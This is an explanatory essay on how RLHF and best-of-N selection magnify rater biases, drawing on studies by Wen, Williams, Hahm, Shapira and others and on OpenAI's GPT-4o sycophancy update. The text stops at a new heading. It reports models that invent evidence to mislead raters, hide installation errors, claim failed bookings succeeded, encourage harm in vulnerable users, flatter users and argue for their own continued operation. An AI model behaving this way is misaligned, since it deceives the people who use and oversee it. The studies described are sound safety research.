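Raters who review AI suggestions have a further reason to accept them, because correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-generated annotations showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them effort. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People with more negative attitudes towards AI, however, corrected the suggestions more often, including when the suggestions were right.

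### Why raters make the same mistakes

Raters who work independently can still make the same mistake because they face the same limits. Checking a fact takes longer than judging tone, so hurried raters may all rely on tone. Raters without specialist knowledge may all accept the same plausible but false claim.

People also share biases in reasoning. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had participants read about Linda, a politically active former philosophy student. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that such biases enter preference labels. They built their training data from test questions and, by default, set the labels to favour the biased answer three times as often as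 the correct one. That ratio is an assumption, not a measurement of how often raters make these mistakes.

### Evidence that the rater cannot see

Even a careful, knowledgeable rater can err without seeing the deciding evidence. In two software installation tasks from Lang and colleagues, the rater sees only a log, and the rater's guess about what the log leaves out can lead to deceptive inflation or overjustification.

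In the first task, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 and appears in the log. A failure that leaves an error message is worth −4. If the assistant suppresses the message, the failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it skipped the task. The rater therefore scores such a log at 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6.

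In the second task, the software logs only errors by default, so a successful run leaves the log empty. The assistant can turn on a detailed log that confirms success, but reading it is a nuisance, which lowers the value of success from 10 to 8. A failure is worth −4 either way. The rater believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that an empty log means success, so the rater gives it a score of 1.

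| Task | Assistant's behaviour | True average | Average to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skips the installation | 0 | −1.6 |
| 1 | Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Installs and suppresses errors | 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Skips the installation | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Installs with the default log | 3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Installs with the detailed log | 2 | 2 |

In the first task, the rater scores suppressing errors above showing them, and this deceptive inflation loses 2 points of true reward. If the rater thought that output with no visible errors hid a failure more than half the time, showing errors would score highest.

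In the second task, the detailed log scores higher, and this overjustification loses 1 point. More trust wouldn't necessarily help, because if the rater believed that silence meant success 90 per cent of the time, skipping the installation would score 9, more than either way of installing.

Lang and colleagues simulated their own versions of these tasks. In the first task, the assistant's behaviour changed at the belief their formulas predicted. In the second, it did so in all but a few cases. The raters were also simulated, so the results show what happens if raters judge from incomplete logs, not how often real raters do. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence that RLHF can produce misleading behaviour when raters have limited time.

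### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that the stress of repeatedly reading distressing material may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort and unconditional validation. This stress could build up during preference work on prompts about self-harm or abuse, or it could begin in another job if the same workers also label violent or abusive content.

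The best-documented part of this account is the psychological strain, which research and press reports describe among content moderators and safety labellers, along with low pay and limited support. There is little direct evidence about people who rank model answers. No one has directly measured how strongly the judgements of RLHF raters are correlated, and the values in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculations, such as a 10-point shift affecting 10 per cent of labels, are illustrative.

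The proposal includes five predictions that could test it. One is that the more distressing material a rater has seen, the more the rater prefers validating answers. Checking this would require companies' records of individual raters. Outsiders could instead test whether a model shows the predicted style more strongly when responding to prompts about trauma or loneliness than to neutral questions. A positive result would not establish the cause, since a company may have deliberately trained the model to be emotionally engaging.

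### AI judges as raters

Developers also use AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. These judges have some biases that people don't share. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, three AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges almost always chose the Markdown version, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as people did.

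AI judges may also favour length more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compares AI and human choices between long-form answers to questions. In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with people (59 per cent), it chose a longer answer over the concise one they preferred. Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, became less accurate when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

The criteria developers give a judge can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in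 others.

Reward models trained on human labels can also depart from human judgement. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four such models, which disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that varied in jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15 per cent of those that varied in list formatting. The models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but still disagreed with people on about 40 per cent of individual pairs. Matching a human average is therefore weak evidence that an AI rater makes the same judgements.

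These comparisons treat people's choices as the reference, so a mistake that people and AI raters share would count as agreement. The misconception test by Sharma and colleagues can reveal such mistakes because it uses statements known to be false. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 rated the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time. People also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, although these averages don't show whether people and the reward model erred on the same ones.

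## How does training magnify a rater bias?

When raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer 62 per cent of the time, a model trained on their choices may give that answer almost every time. How often it does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers.

### Reweighting the starting model

Let the multiplier on the KL penalty be 1/t, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. One policy exactly maximises the average label reward minus this penalty:

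π_t(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(t · r̃(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the average of e^(t · r̃) over its answers to prompt x. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Practical algorithms only approximate this policy.

In the earlier example, the persuasive wrong answer B has a label reward 0.5 higher than the correct answer A. Suppose the reference policy gives B 10 per cent of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. Training at pressure t multiplies these odds by e^(0.5t). At a pressure of 4 the factor is 7.4, and the model gives B about 45 per cent of the time. At a pressure of 10 the factor is 148, and the model gives B 94 per cent of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and then to 0.06. If the labels had matched the true reward,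 a pressure of 4 would have cut the share of B to 0.2 per cent.

A pressure of t = 1 roughly reproduces the raters' preferences. A model that started by giving A and B equally often would then give B 62 per cent of the time, as often as the raters choose it. Above 1, the model favours B more strongly than the raters do. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling t.

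### When a behaviour becomes more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a general rule from this formula. Let g be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the weight e^(t · r̃). The average of g under the trained policy is the average of g · w over the reference policy's answers, divided by the average of w, which is Z. Subtracting the original average of g gives

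change in average g = Cov(g, w) / Z

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that answers showing it tend to have larger weights. The behaviour doesn't have to cause the high scores, as long as it tends to occur in the answers that get them.

The rule becomes simpler when every answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that show it, m₁ the average weight of those answers and m₀ the average weight of the rest. Then

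change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, and conclude that amplification effectively disappears in this case. The table applies the formula to answer B for three starting shares.

| Share of B before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 10 |
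|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |

A wrong answer that starts out rare stays rare under light training, but its rarity protects less as pressure rises. B makes up half of all answers at a pressure of 4.4 if it starts at 10 per cent, and at 13.8 if it starts at 0.1 per cent, so making B 100 times rarer at the start only about triples the pressure needed. The only wrong answers that training can never make common are those the reference policy never gives, because any weight multiplied by zero is still zero.

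### Rare answers with very high scores

Under light optimisation pressure (small t), e^(t · r̃) is approximately 1 + t · r̃, so the change in behaviour is roughly t times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If an answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the behaviour then becomes more common when answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't, and less common when they have a lower one. Under heavy pressure (large t), a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh this difference in averages.

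Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all wrong answers score 1, while correct answers usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. Suppose one correct answer in 100 scores 3, and wrong answers start as 10 per cent of all answers. The share of wrong answers rises to 20 per cent at a pressure of 1 but falls to 0.4 per cent at a pressure of 4, because the few high-scoring correct answers then make up nearly all the answers.

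The same arithmetic can also reduce errors at first and then increase them. If correct answers all score 1, and wrong answers score 0 except for one in 100 that scores 3, the share of wrong answers falls from 10 to 4.6 per cent at a pressure of 1. It then climbs to 77 per cent at a pressure of 4. A developer who tested the model after light training would see an improvement that further training on the same reward would reverse.

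### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also apply a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, they draw N answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest score. Here N is the number of answers, not labels.

For any answer y, let U(y) be the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores no higher than y. A drawn answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1) when there are no ties. Shapira and colleagues use this to show that

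change in average g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This formula describes best-of-N selection exactly, whereas the earlier one describes an ideal that reinforcement learning approximates. As N grows, selection depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers.

In the example, B always outscores A, so best-of-N returns B whenever at least one draw is B. The share of B rises from 10 per cent with one draw to 34 per cent with 4 and 81 per cent with 16. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect this result. If B scored only 0.01 more than A, best-of-16 would still return it 81 per cent of the time, while reinforcement learning at a pressure of 4 would raise its share only to 10.4 per cent. The order-preserving biases that Ji and colleagues studied don't affect best-of-N, because they leave the ranking of answers to a prompt unchanged.

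### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

These formulas take the reward as given. To trace the reward back to raters, Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compare answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average these log-odds over the pairs the reference policy would produce.

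If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, the average log-odds equal the gap between the two groups' average learned rewards. Light training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

How often raters prefer agreement can be a misleading guide to whether training will increase it. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent, which are much worse, win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons. But the average log-odds of agreement winning are −0.09, because the much worse answers lose so heavily, and light training therefore reduces agreement.

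The result weakens when no single score can represent the raters' choices. The reward gap is then at least the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities and all probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent, the correction is 0.22, so average log-odds of 0.5 would still guarantee a reward gap of at least 0.28. If the error is too large, the reward gap can have the opposite sign from the average log-odds. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the average log-odds are 0.32 but the fitted reward is lower for agreement.

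Raters may favour agreement with users on both sides of a political issue. The reward model will then learn to score agreement highly whatever the user believes, so balancing the dataset politically would not remove this kind of bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. It can seem more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The paper does not test this conjecture.

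### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from an existing sycophancy test, many of them from the factual question sets TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guessing that it can. In others the user asks whether the model is sure of its first answer.

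For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers meant to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar across the reward models and question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

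On most prompts, then, the reward models favoured correction. The share that favoured agreement may be partly an artefact, because the two instructions could produce different styles. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone, and acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging manner instead of to agreement. In at least one of their prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

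Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict a change in behaviour. They applied best-of-N selection to a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on example answers. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. A version of the same model that had also gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a graph, so the experiment mainly supports the predicted direction. The comparison with reinforcement learning used only one pair of models.

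### A minimal penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. They require that training should not make the model agree with a false belief more often than the reference policy does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, with

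λ = max(0, (1/t) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, treating B as the agreeing answer gives λ = 0.5 at every pressure. This is exactly B's lead in label reward, so the penalty holds its share at the original 10 per cent.

The penalty prevents amplification but doesn't correct the raters' error. Raters overrate B by 1.5, so after the penalty of 0.5 it still scores as high as A, although its true reward is 1 lower. With unbiased labels, training would have nearly eliminated B.

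Developers would also need information that the preference labels don't contain. They would need to know on which prompts the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all prompts would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. They would also need a way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a view or an answer endorses it through selective framing. The exact penalty differs from prompt to prompt, and calculating it for each one would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, which limits agreement only on average.

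Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### When the model's own answers skew the labels

Raters usually compare answers from the model being trained, and this can reinforce a behaviour that no rater favours. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, that they had fine-tuned to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of its answers were helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and did not use the word.

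GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12 per cent. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the answer without it 79.4 per cent of the time when two answers had similar content.

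The reward model trained on these labels nevertheless learned to favour the word "AI". Given new pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned "AI" higher 76.9 per cent of the time. The labels did not include the raters' reasons, so the reward model could not fully separate the word from the quality of the answers that used it.

The researchers then tested the effect on 500 prompts. Before further training, 19.4 per cent of answers mentioned "AI". The share rose to 100 per cent after reinforcement learning, and also after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 selection raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent.

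The pressure in these training runs was high. The KL multiplier was 0.001 for reinforcement learning (t = 1,000) and 0.1 for DPO (t = 10), though a finite training run may not reach the policy that the formula describes.

In a version without the trigger phrase, best-of-16 raised the share of answers with the word from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent. With 4 draws the share was 81.6 per cent. It would have been 91 per cent if an answer with the word had always won and every prompt had started at the same rate. Hahm and colleagues also saw best-of-N increase nine other behaviours, including sexist propaganda, promotion of Tesla and arguments by the model for its own continued operation.

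To check that people would label the answers in a similar way, the researchers asked 20 participants from Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers, to choose the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. In 36.05 per cent of the 993 usable responses, the best answer mentioned "AI" and the worst did not. The reverse was true in 1.31 per cent. Many of the answers without the word were deliberately bad, so the survey shows that people can recognise better answers but does not suggest that they like the word.

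When answers containing the word were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 raised their share from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent, but the share did not rise when both kinds of answer were about equally good. This fits the covariance rule, under which a behaviour can spread because it occurs alongside something raters reward.

Hahm and colleagues separately tested two ways this can happen. First, they applied best-of-N to the altered model, using four outside reward models that usually scored an answer lower for mentioning "AI". The word still became more common, because the altered model's better answers contained it. Second, they trained two unaltered models using reward models fitted to the skewed labels. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. Biased labels alone can therefore spread the behaviour, but the increase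 was much smaller than in the altered model.

A small proportion of skewed labels can be enough to affect the output. When the researchers mixed such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the word became more common under best-of-N once those pairs made up 5 per cent of the data.

Pessimism would probably not prevent this kind of amplification. The labels contain many good answers with the word and relatively few without it, so a pessimistic algorithm would be more certain about those with it and would tend to choose them. To avoid the word, the algorithm would need labels on good answers that don't use it.

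Collecting new labels on the updated model's answers helped only after several rounds. Once nearly all of the model's answers mentioned "AI", most new pairs had the word in both answers, so they didn't show whether raters wanted it. The share of pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" fell from 41 to 17 per cent over five rounds. In the fifth round, the word spread much more slowly during training, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

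Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist misleading features involved a similar trade-off. With WARM, which averages several reward models, the share of answers mentioning "AI" still reached 100 per cent, because all of those models learn from the same skewed labels and make the same error. InfoRM held the share to at most 59 per cent and RRM to at most 67 per cent, but their answers beat the original model's only 64 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent for WARM. Hahm and colleagues conclude that developers probably need to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour when they generate answers, label them or train on them.

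They also tested for a warning sign: they expected the altered model's answers to affected prompts to form two distinct clusters with different rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and 2 for an ordinary one, but only 44 per cent of the flagged prompts contained the trigger phrase.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their experiments show how RLHF behaves when a strong link exists, but not how common the problem is in deployed models.

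## Does RLHF teach models to convince raters of wrong answers?

RLHF can raise a model's label reward by making its answers more correct or by making its wrong answers harder to recognise. As the reweighting formula shows, RLHF creates an incentive to mislead whenever raters score some wrong answers above right ones, and hardly anyone disputes this. Several experiments and one commercial product also show training producing misleading behaviour in particular systems. There is much less evidence that the effect is large in the pipelines developers normally use.

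### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect with human participants, who spent about 150 hours on the study, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). The paper distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is the true reward r*, here correctness. The human reward is an individual rater's verdict under time pressure. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, and it is the only one that training maximises.

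A model can exploit its training reward without fooling people. Earlier researchers trained a model to write summaries that scored well on an automatic metric but were barely readable. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model would find tricks that also work on people, whose judgments it never receives during training.

Both tasks have known correct answers. In QuALITY, the model gets reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For each question, it picks one of two answers and writes an argument for it. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers. In APPS, the model writes programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem, 34 on average.

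The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They fine-tuned each on good examples and then applied a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO with one of three training rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for the questions, fitted to people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments;
- a general reward model for the questions, fitted to 38,716 preference labels from Chatbot Arena;
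- a fixed rule for the programs, which gives a reward of 1 to any program that passes the two easiest tests for its problem.

The rule for programs imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Full correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

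Raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

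| Setting | Rise in approval | Rater error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of all outputs that raters accepted, and rater error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general one and 18.3 for programs. Correctness barely improved in any setting. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

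If correctness stayed exactly constant, we can also work out from these figures which outputs gained approval. Approving one more wrong output raises approval and error equally, while approving one more correct output raises approval and lowers error. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approvals of correct answers fell by about 4.8, so raters became worse at recognising both good and bad answers.

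Most raters made more errors after the model was trained. Error rates rose for 71 per cent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general reward and 90 per cent with programs. The programming result comes from ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold. Raters didn't reduce their effort. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

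Wen and colleagues judged 250 problems per task, and the model was wrong both before and after RLHF on roughly 100 of them. Each false positive rate is therefore uncertain by about 10 points, but rises of 18 to 24 points would still be unlikely to occur by chance.

Raters' comments suggest how RLHF changed the outputs. Before training, the question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented better evidence. Asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing. After RLHF, the programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters found this code hard to follow, so they wrote tests instead, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One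 such program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the training reward was responsible by repeating the training with the oracle reward and having people judge 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the original training. The oracle reward depended only on the question-answering model's choice of answer, so the model's explanations were unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. This control shows that flaws in the training reward produced the convincing errors, but not whether those flaws are typical of reward models.

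The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on the model trained with RLHF, the best version of the probe did little better than guessing.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues claimed that the misleading behaviour emerged from ordinary training, without any signal designed to encourage it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in a 2026 ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment and found problems while re-running its code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that two features of the question-answering setup made misleading nearly the only thing the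 model could learn.

Both the task-specific and the general reward model received the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, but not the story, so they could not check whether the argument was true. They could only reward arguments that resembled the convincing ones in their training data.

During training, the model received only the beginning of each story because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. In 86 to 88 per cent of examples, it did not. As a check, they had GPT-4o answer the questions from the full text, and it got at least 92 per cent right.

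A model in this position can't learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward model can't penalise it for inventing quotations. When the critics re-ran the original code, the trained model chose the same option about 98 per cent of the time. That option was A in some runs and B in others. Before reinforcement learning, the published model already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time. The critics believe the model guessed and then fabricated evidence to hide that it didn't know the answer.

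To test this, they repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model and had the model justify its answer before stating it. The reward rose during training as before. Accuracy had stayed at around 50 per cent in the original experiment, no better than guessing, but this time it rose from 49 to 72 per cent. (Their appendix describes a rise from 36 to 70 per cent, so the starting point is less certain than the gain.)

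The critics then put the original restrictions back while keeping Llama 3.1 and their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, the pattern they define as reward hacking. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. The result also weakens their claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking, since the choice of model or the order of answer and argument must have contributed. Their definition is also narrow, because a model whose reward rises while accuracy stays at chance may still be learning to persuade. Wen and colleagues reported higher approval with little change in correctness.

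Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, and a single run took eight high-end GPUs about three days. More importantly, they ran no human study. Their model learned to answer more questions correctly, but they did not measure whether its remaining errors had become more convincing. Both could happen at once. Suppose raters accepted 46.7 per cent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards, the rates found with the original general reward, while wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every hundred. Raters would then accept 24 wrong answers per hundred before training and 20 afterwards, so users would be slightly better off overall even though each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

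The problems in the programming task were milder. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have rewarded dense code, which is harder for people to read. They checked the data but did not repeat the training.

### How much of the result survives

In correspondence with their critics, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, arguing that real raters also judge with limited information because nobody can check every claim against a long article in a few minutes. Wen added that judges in the earlier experiment that supplied the task-specific training data hadn't seen the full text either.

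This defence fits the reward model better than the model in training. A reward model without access to the story resembles the rater in Lang and colleagues' installation tasks, who sees only a log. But the judges in the earlier experiment had other aids for assessing an argument, and Wen and colleagues' own raters could read the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Withholding the story from the model in training removes its chance to succeed honestly, which developers would normally try to avoid, and doesn't represent any limit on raters.

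Readers of the original paper could hardly have noticed the issue. An appendix table omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of the story. Readers could easily have taken both omissions as shorthand.

The critics do not dispute the finding that raters accepted more wrong outputs after training. For the question-answering task, the experiment shows that a model learns to write convincing falsehoods when it can't find the truth and its evaluator can't check it. The oracle control doesn't support a broader conclusion, because it compares a perfect reward with one that lacked the story. It doesn't test a reward model that has the story but also has ordinary human biases.

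The critique applies less to the programming result, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. That result shows that a model trained to pass two easy tests writes programs whose errors people miss when they also rely on easy tests. Its limitation is that the researchers wrote the reward rule by hand instead of fitting it to preference labels. Neither task supports using the reported increases of 18 to 24 points as an estimate for commercial systems.

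### Training on users' approval

The critics distinguish annotators, who are paid to rate answers, from users, who rate answers to their own questions. Carroll's earlier paper with Williams and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), explains why users are easier to exploit. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, but it can learn a lot about a user from their conversation.

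Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already gone through safety training. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on its conversations and trained it on them with a method that needs no paired comparisons. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations covered four situations:

- a user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs;
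- a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it;
- a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking;
- a user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the third situation the model left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and in the fourth it agreed with extreme political views.

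In these runs, every simulated user rated such behaviour highly. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only a small minority respond that way. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It used background details in the conversation to distinguish the two groups, and the result held even when the description did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

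The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, so good ratings from independent users don't offset bad ratings from vulnerable ones if the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking. At the exact optimum, the share of vulnerable users doesn't affect how the model treats them. In practice, training on fewer conversations with vulnerable users might take longer to produce the same behaviour.

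The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so these standard checks missed the problem. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total, improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter often let through.

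The researchers saw similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and the researchers describe the harmful-choice scenario as unrealistic because users who made that choice had good experiences and gave high ratings. The experiments show what a model will learn if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't estimate how many real users do.

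### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI supplied evidence from a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

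The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several reward signals in training, covering qualities such as correctness and safety. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

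Adding a signal can reverse which answer training favours, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 1.5 points lower on user ratings. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher once the weight on user ratings exceeds 40 per cent, even if neither signal changes.

User approval affected the release as well as the training. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated test results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. Choosing between candidate models by user approval is the same kind of selection as best-of-N,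 applied to whole models instead of answers.

The episode is strong evidence that the effect can occur in a widely used system trained on several signals at once, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things together, including how the model used memory and recent data, and published no experiment that separates their effects. The episode also concerns flattery and emotional validation. OpenAI's account does not measure whether users came to believe more false statements, which is what Wen and colleagues studied.

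### Indifference to the truth

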